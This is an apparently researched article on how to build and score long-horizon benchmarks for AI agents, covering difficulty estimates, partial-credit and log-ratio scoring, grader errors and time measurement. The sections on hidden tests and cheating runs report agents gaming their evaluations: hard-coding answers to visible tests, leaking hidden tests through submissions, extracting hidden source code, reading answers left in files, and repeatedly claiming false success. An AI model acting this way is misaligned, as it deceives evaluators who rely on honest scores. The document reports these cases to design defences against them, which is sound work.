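Models can estimate very cheaply how long a task would take a person, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* shows the uses and limits of this method. WeirdML is a set of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as recognising a shape from scattered points. Its creator couldn't afford to time people, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses estimates from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model estimated how long a typical AI researcher, without AI help, would need to reach five different scores on each task. The prompts included the full task description and, where available, examples of code that had reached various scores.

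The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator had estimated three of the tasks before looking at the models' answers, and those estimates were a third of the models' for the easiest score and an eighth for the hardest. With the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 38 hours. Adjusting the estimates to match the creator's cuts the horizons to between a third and an eighth, but the doubling time only changes from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

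The trend is therefore more reliable than the hours, but it could still be wrong. The gap between the models' time estimates and the creator's grew with difficulty, and that kind of error distorts a trend. Nobody knows whose estimates were closer to the truth, because there are no measured times. Oddly, GPT-5's time horizon was also shorter when calculated from the high scores than from the low ones. Either the estimates are wrong, or an hour spent getting the last few points is harder for an AI than an hour spent writing routine code.

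Where measured times exist, models estimate task length only moderately well. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with human data. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates fell within too narrow a range. On Cybench, a set of competition hacking challenges, the models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. Epoch AI cites a more encouraging check by METR, in which model estimates came within a factor of two to three of human ones. But the human figures were also estimates, not measured times, so both could share the same mistakes.

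### Counting size

A count, such as lines of code, avoids guesswork about people, and it may be all the builder needs for a ladder made from one family of problems. But converting it to hours is unreliable. Shape of Code points out that developers write different amounts of code for the same function, and that advance estimates of line counts are very inaccurate. For gotree, Epoch AI's time range implies that an engineer would write between 190 and 1,600 lines per working day, so knowing the line count doesn't narrow the estimate of human time.

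### Working backwards from failures

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, needs no human times. It infers the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For agents, the simplest version gives each agent one number, its ability $\theta$, and each task one number, its difficulty $b$. The chance that the agent solves the task is

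$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance is 73 percent if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 percent if it is two units above, and 27 percent if it is one unit below. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. Only the differences between these numbers matter, because adding five to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions the same.

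*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive computer security, applies this formula to 250 tasks that each agent attempted four times. The fitted model predicts that the strongest agent is more likely to fail than pass on 66 of the tasks, with a 95 percent range of 48 to 78. A ladder builder can use such a figure to see how much the strongest agent can still improve on the existing tasks.

But the method can't measure how hard a rung is if no agent has solved it. Raising the estimated difficulty of such a task always makes the results slightly more probable, so the data put no upper limit on it. A task just beyond the best agent looks the same as one that nobody will solve for ten years. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved. The estimate of $b$ also depends on which agents took the test, so adding new agents can change the estimated difficulty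 of old rungs.

Fitted difficulty also mixes different reasons for failure. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that it can reflect whether a task is feasible at all, how strict its grader is and how familiar the agents are with it. An unfair hidden test, for example, makes a task look hard. Another obstacle is practical, as many major agent benchmarks don't publish task-by-task results, according to *Agent psychometrics* (2026).

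Liu and colleagues connected this scale to human time. Their version of the formula lets some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others. On METR's tasks, each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time explained 81 percent of the variation. The line can be used to estimate times for tasks that nobody has timed. On Cybench, 92.3 percent of its predictions were between half and double the time of the first human team or person to solve the challenge, which is better than the AI models did by guessing. But because the line is based on METR's human times, it has the same weakness on long tasks.

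The line relating human time to difficulty for AI may not be quite straight. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a line that could bend to data from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. It therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because people spend much of a short task reading. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that instructions and submission rules often took up a quarter to three quarters of the time.

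### Is a longer task a harder one?

Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty altogether, arguing that tasks are hard in different ways that hours can't put on a single scale. Claude Shannon needed about five years to work out information theory, and Roald Amundsen needed about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call the voyage three fifths as hard. Digging a canal alone with a shovel would take longer than either and require no new ideas. The critics add that time horizons don't seem to describe differences between people, since nobody would explain Isaac Newton's achievements by the length of the tasks he could finish.

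One reply is that AI systems have different limits from people, so a good measure of difficulty for them needn't explain Newton's case. Working memory, for instance, separates strong human thinkers from weak ones, but it might matter little among AI systems that all have plenty of it. Another reply is that the link between time and difficulty has been observed, and it doesn't need a theory to support it. Across METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success. A plausible reason for the link is that longer intellectual tasks usually involve more planning, more possible approaches and more chances to go wrong.

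These replies are convincing for tasks like METR's, which are software problems that a computer can grade. They don't show that the same link holds for work like Shannon's, where nobody could have written the grader in advance. Even for ordinary computer use, the time a task takes a person only loosely predicts how hard it is for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76.3 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44.4 percent of those that take less than half an hour. Many of the short tasks depend on reading a screen and clicking in the right place, which people hardly notice as work.

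If length isn't enough to rate a task's difficulty, the builder could try to correct for other things that make it hard. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each extra messiness point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. However, they chose these properties partly because they expected them to trouble current models, so the effect may be smaller for other models.

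In a 2026 analysis of METR's data, GPT-5.4 worked inside each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 mostly yes-or-no properties, including whether the agent could easily check its own score, whether known approaches were enough, and whether the job split into short pieces. The analyst then calculated how much better or worse four recent models had done on each task than predicted from the time humans need for it, and tested whether any property explained the difference.

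Almost none of the task properties tested helped predict how hard a task was for an agent. The three that the analyst had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Tasks that needed only known approaches were easier than expected, but the result was barely significant on one of three statistical measures. Novelty and ease of checking may still matter, because all the tasks were software problems with automatic graders and may not have varied enough for an effect to appear. The analyst also checked only some of GPT-5.4's grades, and a model that cheated scored zero even on a task it could have solved honestly. Even so, these results leave a builder without a tested formula for turning human hours into difficulty for an agent.

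### Choosing a scale and carrying its error forward

For a growing-size ladder, the builder should rate each rung by its size, such as the number of units in a chemical plant, and convert size to hours only if people have completed some of the rungs. For a ladder of unlike tasks, human time is the best common unit, provided the builder specifies whose time it is. The builder should time several people on each rung the budget covers and collect separate estimates from several experts for the higher rungs. Model estimates can fill gaps once the builder has compared them with timed tasks on the same ladder. Item response theory is most useful for checking these ratings. A rung that is far harder for agents than its size or human time suggests may have an unfair test or contain a new obstacle.

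Each rung should have a low, a middle and a high difficulty rating, along with the method used to estimate them. The evaluator then picks a random value from each rung's range, calculates the final result, and repeats this about a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the ratings affects the final result.

The random picks must allow for errors that many rungs share. If the ratings of 16 tasks are each off by an independent factor of three, the errors largely cancel, and the geometric mean of the ratings is typically off by a factor of only about 1.3. If one expert rated all 16 tasks three times too high, the mean is off by the full factor of three. In METR's data, ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on time horizons by only 14 percent, but a shared error as large as the typical difference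 between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, because an error that multiplies all the times equally does not change the growth rate.

An error that grows with task length distorts the measured rate of progress. Suppose agents progress from one-hour to 16-hour tasks in two years, which is four doublings, or one every six months. If the builder has rated the 16-hour tasks at 64 hours, the same progress looks like six doublings, or one every four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out the opposite error in METR's data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look too slow. A builder can guard against this by having the same people work on both low and high rungs.

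## Scoring a run and checking that a success is real

After rating the rungs, the evaluator has to decide what counts as success on each one. The simplest score is pass or fail. MirrorCode uses it, so even the near-perfect rebuild of gotree scores zero. Partial credit gives the agent points for each stage it completes. A continuous score measures how good the result is, such as how fast the agent's program runs, and can keep rising after the agent beats the best human solution. Any of these scores means little if the agent copied the answer or the grader made a mistake.

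### Partial credit

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* splits each of its 46 tasks into subtasks. The grader gives subtask $k$ a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1, and the run's score is the weighted average

$R = \dfrac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$

where $w_k$ is the weight of subtask $k$. Some subtasks are yes-or-no, such as whether a script runs without errors. Others depend on closeness, with full marks for matching a published figure within a tolerance and less as the error grows. Suppose a chemical plant simulator has four equally weighted subtasks and scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Then $R$ is 0.625. If the last subtask counts double, the same work scores 0.5.

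In the first version of the test, 17 models made 782 runs. Only 50 runs reached 0.95, which counts as a pass, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491 fell in between, and 90 of those scored at least 0.75. Ten of the models had no perfect run, so counting only perfect runs would have tied them at zero.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 46 tasks, repairs faults in them and in the grading software, and adds 31 more, for a total of 77. Runs can now last three hours instead of 90 minutes, and the grader scores the work every 30 minutes. In 30 of the new tasks, called reconstructions, the agent sees the output of a working scientific or engineering program in six situations and has to write a program that also gives the right output in three hidden ones. The average score of 15 models on these 30 tasks is 0.221 when graded pass or fail and 0.653 with partial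 credit.

If a passing run scores 1 either way, the failed runs must have averaged about 0.55:

$\dfrac{0.653 - 0.221}{1 - 0.221} \approx 0.55$

Li and colleagues conclude that pass-or-fail scoring often treats hours of useful progress as total failure. The gap does show that most failed runs produced something the grader could credit, but the agents hadn't necessarily done 55 percent of the work. That figure depends on how the builder chose and weighted the stages, and the last stage may be harder than all the others together.

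An agent can also earn some partial credit without solving any of the problem. Many of the same researchers built a separate set of 3,000 reconstruction tasks, described by Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. They tried three fake solutions that simply return one of the public example outputs. The fakes matched 34 to 44 percent of the hidden output fields but passed no task. (They couldn't have, since the researchers released only tasks that all three fakes failed.)

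The two sets of tasks use different partial scores, and version 2.0 has a check against memorised outputs, so subtracting 0.34 or 0.44 from 0.55 would not be valid. But an evaluator who reports partial credit should also report the score a fake solution gets. If a fake scored 0.4, a run at 0.55 would be a quarter of the way from the fake to a full solution.

The fact that a program runs is especially weak evidence that it solves the task. In the set of 3,000 tasks, Qwen3.8-Max wrote 2,781 programs that ran, but 1,591 of them gave the same output for different hidden inputs. One task was to write a program that designs a snap-fit box with a lid. The public example was 16 mm high and the hidden one was 21 mm. Seven of the eight models tested produced a valid 3D file containing a flat plate instead of a box.

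Partial credit is more useful for following an agent through a single run, because it shows changes that a single verdict at the end would not. In version 2.0, the average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier one, mostly in games and puzzles, where a late move can ruin good work.

Whether an agent has cleared a rung depends on the pass mark. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 37 of the 77 tasks with a pass mark of 0.95 but only 33 when a perfect score of 1 was required. On a task with 20 equally weighted subtasks, an agent can score 0.95 while completely failing one of them, even if that subtask is the task's main goal. It is safer to require every essential subtask for a pass and to report partial credit separately.

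### One pass mark shows one band of ability

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests with no single right answer, in which contestants compete for the highest score. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored the published runs of 145 models on it. They went down the ranking of the top ten and started a new group whenever a model was significantly worse than the current group's leader. Ranking by contest score produced three groups, although with only 40 contests the data firmly support just two.

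Dong and colleagues then scored the same runs as pass or fail, where a run passed if it at least matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became a single group. Nearly half of all the runs beat the median human, and a narrow win scored the same as an enormous one. Partial credit for getting close to the median human didn't help separate the best models, because they were already above it.

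A pass mark chosen to separate older models put the top ten models released after 2025 in one group. The usual remedy is to raise the mark. When Dong and colleagues raised it to the contest winner's score, those ten models split into two groups, but 89 percent of the older models scored zero on every contest. Models on the same side of a pass mark get the same result, so raising it helps distinguish strong models but makes weak ones harder to tell apart.

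Using six pass marks per contest worked much better and split the newer top ten into three groups. A ladder already has some of this advantage because its rungs are pass marks at different levels of difficulty. Its pass-or-fail scores fail to separate agents only when they clear the same rungs, which is most likely when the steps between rungs are large or the top rung is too easy.

### A score that can exceed the reference

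A continuous score can separate agents that all pass. Let $J$ be the quantity that matters, such as running time, with the value $J_{\text{base}}$ for a simple baseline solution and $J_{\text{ref}}$ for a strong reference solution. Dong and colleagues derive their score from two requirements. It shouldn't depend on whether the evaluator records seconds or milliseconds, so it can depend only on the ratio $x = J/J_{\text{base}}$. Successive improvements should also add up. If an agent halves the running time and then cuts what remains to a third, it should earn the credit for a halving plus the credit for a cut to a third. In symbols,

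$f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)$

Writing $x = e^s$, $y = e^t$ and $g(t) = f(e^t)$ turns this into $g(s+t) = g(s) + g(t)$. The only continuous functions with that property are straight lines through zero, $g(t) = kt$, so $f(x) = k \log x$. Giving the reference a score of 1 fixes $k$, and the score is

$\dfrac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}$

Dong and colleagues set negative scores to 0 and scores above 3 to 3. A result that fails the validity check scores 0, however fast it is.

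Suppose the baseline takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 25, which is two halvings. A run at 50 seconds is one halving, so it scores 0.5. A run at 5 seconds scores $\log 0.05/\log 0.25 \approx 2.16$. A run at 1 second would score 3.32, but the limit reduces this to 3. The table compares these scores with a pass mark at 25 seconds and with a linear score, $(J - J_{\text{base}})/(J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{base}})$, which is floored at 0 but not capped.

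| Running time | Pass mark | Log-ratio | Linear, using time | Linear, using speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 s | Fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 s | Fail | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25 s | Pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 s | Pass | 2.16 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| 1 s | Pass | 3 | 1.32 | 33 |

The linear score changes completely if the evaluator records speed instead of time, while the log-ratio stays the same. A few tasks can also determine the result under a linear score. On ALE-Bench, 5 percent of the tasks accounted for 79 percent of the linear total, compared with 11 percent of the log-ratio total.

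The upper limit of 3 is a convention, but some limit is necessary. SWE-fficiency, a test of speeding up existing code, includes a task where the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast. Without a limit, an agent that doubled the program's speed would score about 693, and Dong and colleagues calculate that this one task would make up a third of the total score. On ALE-Bench the limit affected only 4 percent of runs. If the limit applies often, the reference is probably too weak and the builder should replace it.

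Some tests already measure a quantity that could serve as a score, but report only a pass or a fail. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the query but reports only whether the time is within a limit. Dong and colleagues found 18 tasks like this and reran 13 of them with the measurement printed. On a portfolio optimisation task, three models passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 made the program a median of 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it 1.3 times as fast.

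The method doesn't help when there is nothing to measure above the pass mark. In METR's data, only 3.7 percent of runs beat the reference. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring by medal split the top ten into four groups, while the continuous score split them into only three. Dong and colleagues also sampled 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, and found none with a suitable quantity to measure. MirrorCode has the same problem, because a program's output either matches the original's or doesn't.

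A scientific program may have one quantity worth scoring and another that only needs to meet a target. For a Boltzmann solver, the evaluator could require agreement with CLASS to 0.1 percent and then score the speed of the solvers that pass. A solver that matched CLASS to 0.001 percent wouldn't be a hundred times better as physics than one that just met the target. Dong and colleagues recommend separating pass conditions from scores in general. They also keep cost out of the score, because a score that included it on ALE-Bench mostly ranked the models by cost.

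A high continuous score applies only to the rung where the agent earned it. An agent that writes a very fast simulator for a plant with four units may still fail on a plant with 64.

### Keeping the tests away from the agent

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate an agent's success on 30 tasks, which range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

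Every leading agent scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were often far lower, especially for large programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. In one case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests instead of a working compiler.

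Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent games its score. That seems too strong, since many of the failures come from features that work alone but fail when combined, a problem honest programmers also have. Whatever the cause, visible tests tend to overstate success most on large programs, although program size explains only about a fifth of the variation. A ladder's high rungs therefore need especially thorough hidden tests of how the parts work together.

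Hidden tests should also use values that the examples don't cover. In one reconstruction task, Qwen3.8-Max's program repaired robot descriptions correctly in all six public cases, then failed on a hidden one because it tried to convert an unfamiliar category to a whole number. Such tests would also have exposed the unexplained factor of 0.27 in Nguyen's program.

The agent must not be able to access or alter the grader. The first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* ran the grader at the end, in the same container (an isolated software environment) where the agent had worked. The second version also grades during the run, which creates more chances for hidden material to leak. Li and colleagues therefore separated the grader from the agent's running programs, cleared the grader's logs before the agent resumed, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had accessed hidden files.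 They replaced affected results with clean reruns.

MirrorCode grades runs in a separate environment that compares only logged outputs. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold. This is good evidence that MirrorCode resists the attacks those agents could think of, but a stronger model may find others, so Epoch AI would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

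An agent's own report of success is poor evidence. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the scaffold checks the work when an agent says it has finished, and sends the agent back if the work fails. GPT-6 Astra typically first claimed to have finished after seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 claims on tasks that it never solved. Across all models, 92 percent of the claims came from runs that never passed. The agent also learns from each rejection that something is still wrong, which is help it wouldn't get in a project where nobody knows the right answer, so the evaluator should report how many rejections came before a pass.

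### When the grader is wrong

A sealed grader can still accept bad work. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified by covering parts of the code that the existing tests missed and by creating plausible but wrong patches (proposed code changes) to find further gaps. The stronger tests rejected 19.78 percent of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

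Using the same stronger tests, Dong and colleagues found that 30 agents lost between 10.8 and 23.2 percent of their passes, with a median of 17.7 percent. Agents next to each other in the ranking were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, so their order meant very little. These figures are accurate only if the new tests are correct, and some of those tests may reject good patches.

Graders also fail some runs that should pass. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of OSWorld that found about one in six failed runs should have passed. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of 46 tasks in the first *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* and 14 of 47 in a nearly identical part of the second. Having twice as much time probably accounts for some of the increase, and repairs to the tasks and graders may too.

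A builder can estimate both kinds of error by having people judge a sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdict. For their set of 3,000 tasks, Li, Shi and colleagues did this with 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs. The grader wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two, an error rate of 2 percent each way. How much harm this does depends on the rung. If the agent truly succeeds in a fraction $p$ of runs, the share of its passes that are false is

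$\dfrac{0.02(1-p)}{0.02(1-p) + 0.98p}$

When $p$ is 50 percent, 2 percent of passes are false. The share rises to 16 percent when $p$ is 10 percent, and to half when $p$ is 2 percent. On a rung that the agent can't do at all, every pass is false, and an evaluator who makes 24 independent runs has a 38 percent chance of seeing at least one. The first success on a high rung therefore most needs a human check. The 2 percent rate at which failed runs are scored as passes is also uncertain, since two errors in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

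### Solutions the model already knew

A correct program may not be the agent's own work if the model saw the original in training. For MirrorCode, Epoch AI compared the findings of its memorisation screen with the agents' results. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed to rebuild some that did, so memorisation was neither always necessary nor always enough. Epoch AI reasonably concludes that memorisation didn't dominate the results, but the comparison can't show how much memorisation raised the average.

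*ReproBAIT* (2026), a test in which agents rebuild AI tools for biology from a paper or only its abstract, screened for memorisation in two ways. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the records of 72 runs for details that the agent had not been given. It found clear signs of recall in 7 runs and possible signs in 17. Of these 24 runs, 17 involved a tool called PMPNN. The second screen measured how much of the agent's code matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens. The match averaged 6.3 percent when Claude Opus 5 rebuilt PMPNN from the abstract alone, but never exceeded 0.3 percent for another tool, RFD3. Memorisation can evidently vary a lot between tasks, so a benchmark builder should screen each one.

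A low match doesn't prove that the work is original. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) points out that two pieces of code can do the same thing and look different, so a model might reproduce a program's logic without its wording. A more direct test is to change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the chemical plant example, the builder could give one reactor an invented rate law. An agent that had only memorised a standard simulator would then fail, while one that could write a simulator could still succeed by following the description.

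### Runs that cheat

Long runs give an agent time to look for shortcuts. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to help examine 1,300 runs on 20 long software tasks, and found that the agent tried to get around the intended work in 13.8 percent of them. The paper distinguishes an attempt, such as reading a solution file, from a bypass that ends up in the submitted work and from one that earns a pass. This matters because an agent might probe the grader, find nothing and then do the task as intended. An evaluator needs to decide how to treat such runs before seeing the scores.

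METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed how much the rule can matter. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to score better. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

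Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At METR's estimated rate of one doubling every 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress.

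None of the three treatments is fully satisfactory. Counting the runs as failures is METR's standard method and the safest way to measure what the model showed it could do under the rules. But it may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding bugs in the test. Leaving them out, in this case, left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

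METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far beyond its competitors. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends on the whole pipeline. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. Printing a continuous measurement can also help find runs that cheated. In Dong and colleagues' rerun, two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex passed by cheating, and both had measurements that stood out from the rest.

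### Before calling a rung cleared

Some checks should be done before the first run. Desai and colleagues accept a task only if the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. They also have a separate agent search for ways to pass without doing the work, and revise the task if it finds one. A builder can also check that a fake solution that returns the example outputs fails. The reference solution should pass several times in a row, since a grader that relies on timing or random numbers may occasionally reject good work.

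When an agent passes, the evaluator can check the result in this order:

1. Copy only the submitted program to a clean machine and grade it again, so that nothing the agent left running can affect the score.
2. Generate new instances that did not exist during the run, and include values outside the range of the examples. For the chemical plant, also check that mass and energy balance across every unit, which doesn't depend on the reference simulator being right.
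3. Search the program and the record of the run for stored answers, unexplained constants like Nguyen's 0.27, access to hidden files, and details that the agent had no way to know.
4. Ask an expert who hasn't seen the grader's verdict to judge the result. On high rungs, where false passes make up a larger share, the expert should examine every pass. On lower rungs a sample is enough, and it should include some failures.

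The evaluator should also decide in advance how many runs must pass. Suppose the rule is at least half, and an agent passes 13 of 24 runs on plants with 16 units. The evaluator then searches the records and finds that in two of the passing runs, the agent read the correct results from a file the grader had left behind. Counting those two runs as failures gives 11 of 24, which misses the rung, while excluding them gives 11 of 22, which clears it. Deleting the file and repeating the two runs would be better than either calculation.

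## Measuring time: human hours, elapsed hours and machine hours

Once an evaluator has confirmed that an agent cleared a rung, there are at least four ways to count the hours it took. For a single job, these counts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Suppose a skilled engineer would need 40 hours to write a simulator for a chemical plant. An evaluator gives the job to four agents, which split the work. They start together and stop after 6, 5, 5 and 4 hours. While working, they run test simulations that keep 32 processor cores busy for three hours.

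| Clock | Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | 40 hours | How large the job is for a person |
| Wall-clock time | 6 hours | How long someone waits for the result |
| Summed agent time | 20 agent-hours | How long the agents worked in total |
| Processor time | 96 core-hours | How much work the simulations took |

The agents were nearly seven times as fast as the engineer by wall-clock time, but only twice as fast by summed agent time. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't work out one from the other.

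Human time and wall-clock time are easy to confuse because both often appear as "hours" next to a model's name. METR's 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the model might finish such a task in one hour. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that time horizons don't measure how well an agent controls its own running time.

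### Twelve times faster for the same thread-time

The RSA numbers show how much wall-clock time and processor time can differ. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored the 100-digit RSA-100 twice on one PC with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 7600X processor. The program msieve, running sequentially, took 1 hour, 32 minutes and 59 seconds. Another program, cado-nfs, took 7 minutes and 42 seconds using 12 threads (streams of instructions that a processor runs side by side).

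Elapsed time fell by a factor of $5{,}579/462 \approx 12.1$, from 5,579 seconds on one thread to 462 seconds on 12. Total thread-time barely changed, since 12 threads running for 462 seconds use 5,544 thread-seconds, or 92.4 minutes, compared with 93.0 minutes for the single-threaded run.

The 92.4 minutes assume that every thread was busy from start to finish. Stamm-Wilbrandt's logs for factoring two other numbers show 10.3 and 10.9 seconds of processor time per elapsed second rather than 12, partly because some stages of the calculation make little use of extra threads. At those rates, RSA-100 would have needed between 79 and 84 minutes of processor time. The processor runs two threads on each core, so counting its six cores for 462 seconds gives 46 core-minutes, half of the 92.4 minutes. "Machine hours" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says whether the unit is a thread, a core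 or a whole computer, and whether it counts reserved time or busy time.

The close match between the thread-times is partly a coincidence. On RSA-110, msieve took 13 hours and 44 minutes, and cado-nfs took just under 15 minutes. Elapsed time fell about 56-fold, with a factor of 12 coming from the use of more threads and a factor of 4.6 from cado-nfs needing less thread-time. Evaluators need to measure both elapsed time and thread-time to tell whether an agent shortened the wait by using more threads or reduced the work by finding a better method.

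### How EdgeBench follows a run

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, records how an agent's score changes over at least 12 hours, whereas most tests record the score at the end of a run. Its 134 tasks consist of 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 games. The team recorded an average of 57.2 hours of expert effort per task, with a maximum of 320.

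The agent works in one container and can submit its files to a grader in another. The grader returns a score or other feedback, which the agent can use to improve its work. The system also copies the work at fixed intervals (every 30 minutes in one task the team describes) and grades the copy without showing the agent the result. The team can therefore follow progress even when an agent submits nothing for hours. If the agent quits early or crashes, the scaffold tries to resume the run.

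The team ran five models three times on each task: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 and two versions of GPT, 5.4 and 5.5. At 12 hours per run, that makes

$134 \times 5 \times 3 \times 12 = 24{,}120$ hours,

and further experiments, with some runs lasting 72 hours, bring the total to about 38,000. This is summed agent time. A single agent would have needed more than four years.

For each model, the team averaged the best score so far over all the tasks. Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after 12. The team found that such curves closely follow the formula

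$S(t) = \dfrac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$

which it calls a log-sigmoid. Here $t$ is the elapsed time and $S_{\max}$ is the score that the curve approaches but never reaches. The curve gets to half of that score at time $t_{\text{mid}}$. The exponent $\beta$ sets how tightly the progress clusters around $t_{\text{mid}}$. The table shows the scores when $S_{\max}$ is 60 and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is 2 hours.

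| Elapsed time | Score if $\beta = 1$ | Score if $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 30 | 30 |
| 6 hours | 45 | 54 |
| 12 hours | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| 24 hours | 55.4 | 59.6 |

The formula is easier to understand after rearranging it:

$\dfrac{S}{S_{\max} - S} = \left(\dfrac{t}{t_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{\beta}$

The left side is the ratio of points gained to points still available. When $\beta$ is 1, doubling the time doubles this ratio. The ratio is 1 after two hours (30 points gained, 30 left), 3 after six hours and 6 after 12. Going from 12 to 24 hours doubles it but adds only four points, because few points are left.

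*EdgeBench* also offers a theory of why progress should look like this. Let $x = S/S_{\max}$ be the share of the available points the agent already has. Finished parts of a task make other parts possible, as when a program that runs at all makes it possible to find its bugs, so progress should grow with $x$. It should also grow with $1 - x$, the share still to be won. The theory further assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching by a constant, so that equal steps take multiples of time and the natural scale is the logarithm of time. Together these assumptions give

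$\dfrac{dx}{d \ln t} = \beta x (1 - x)$

and the log-sigmoid is the solution.

### How much the good fit is worth

The curve explains at least 99.7 percent of the variation in the 12-hour averages for all five models, and at least 99.3 percent in 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18. A curve fitted to only the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for every model.

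These results are less impressive than they sound. A best-so-far score can never fall, and an average of hundreds of such scores will nearly always be a smooth rising line, which a formula with three adjustable numbers can usually fit. The five models also gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, the period the forecast covers, so a forecast of no further progress would also have been close.

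Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, made that comparison with trajectories from EdgeBench and AutoLab, another set of long research and engineering tasks. They predicted later average scores in ten task categories from earlier ones. Assuming no further progress gave a typical error of 3.10 points, and fitting an S-shaped curve to each model reduced this only slightly, to 2.52. Their own method, which also uses the models' scores on other tests, reached 2.31.

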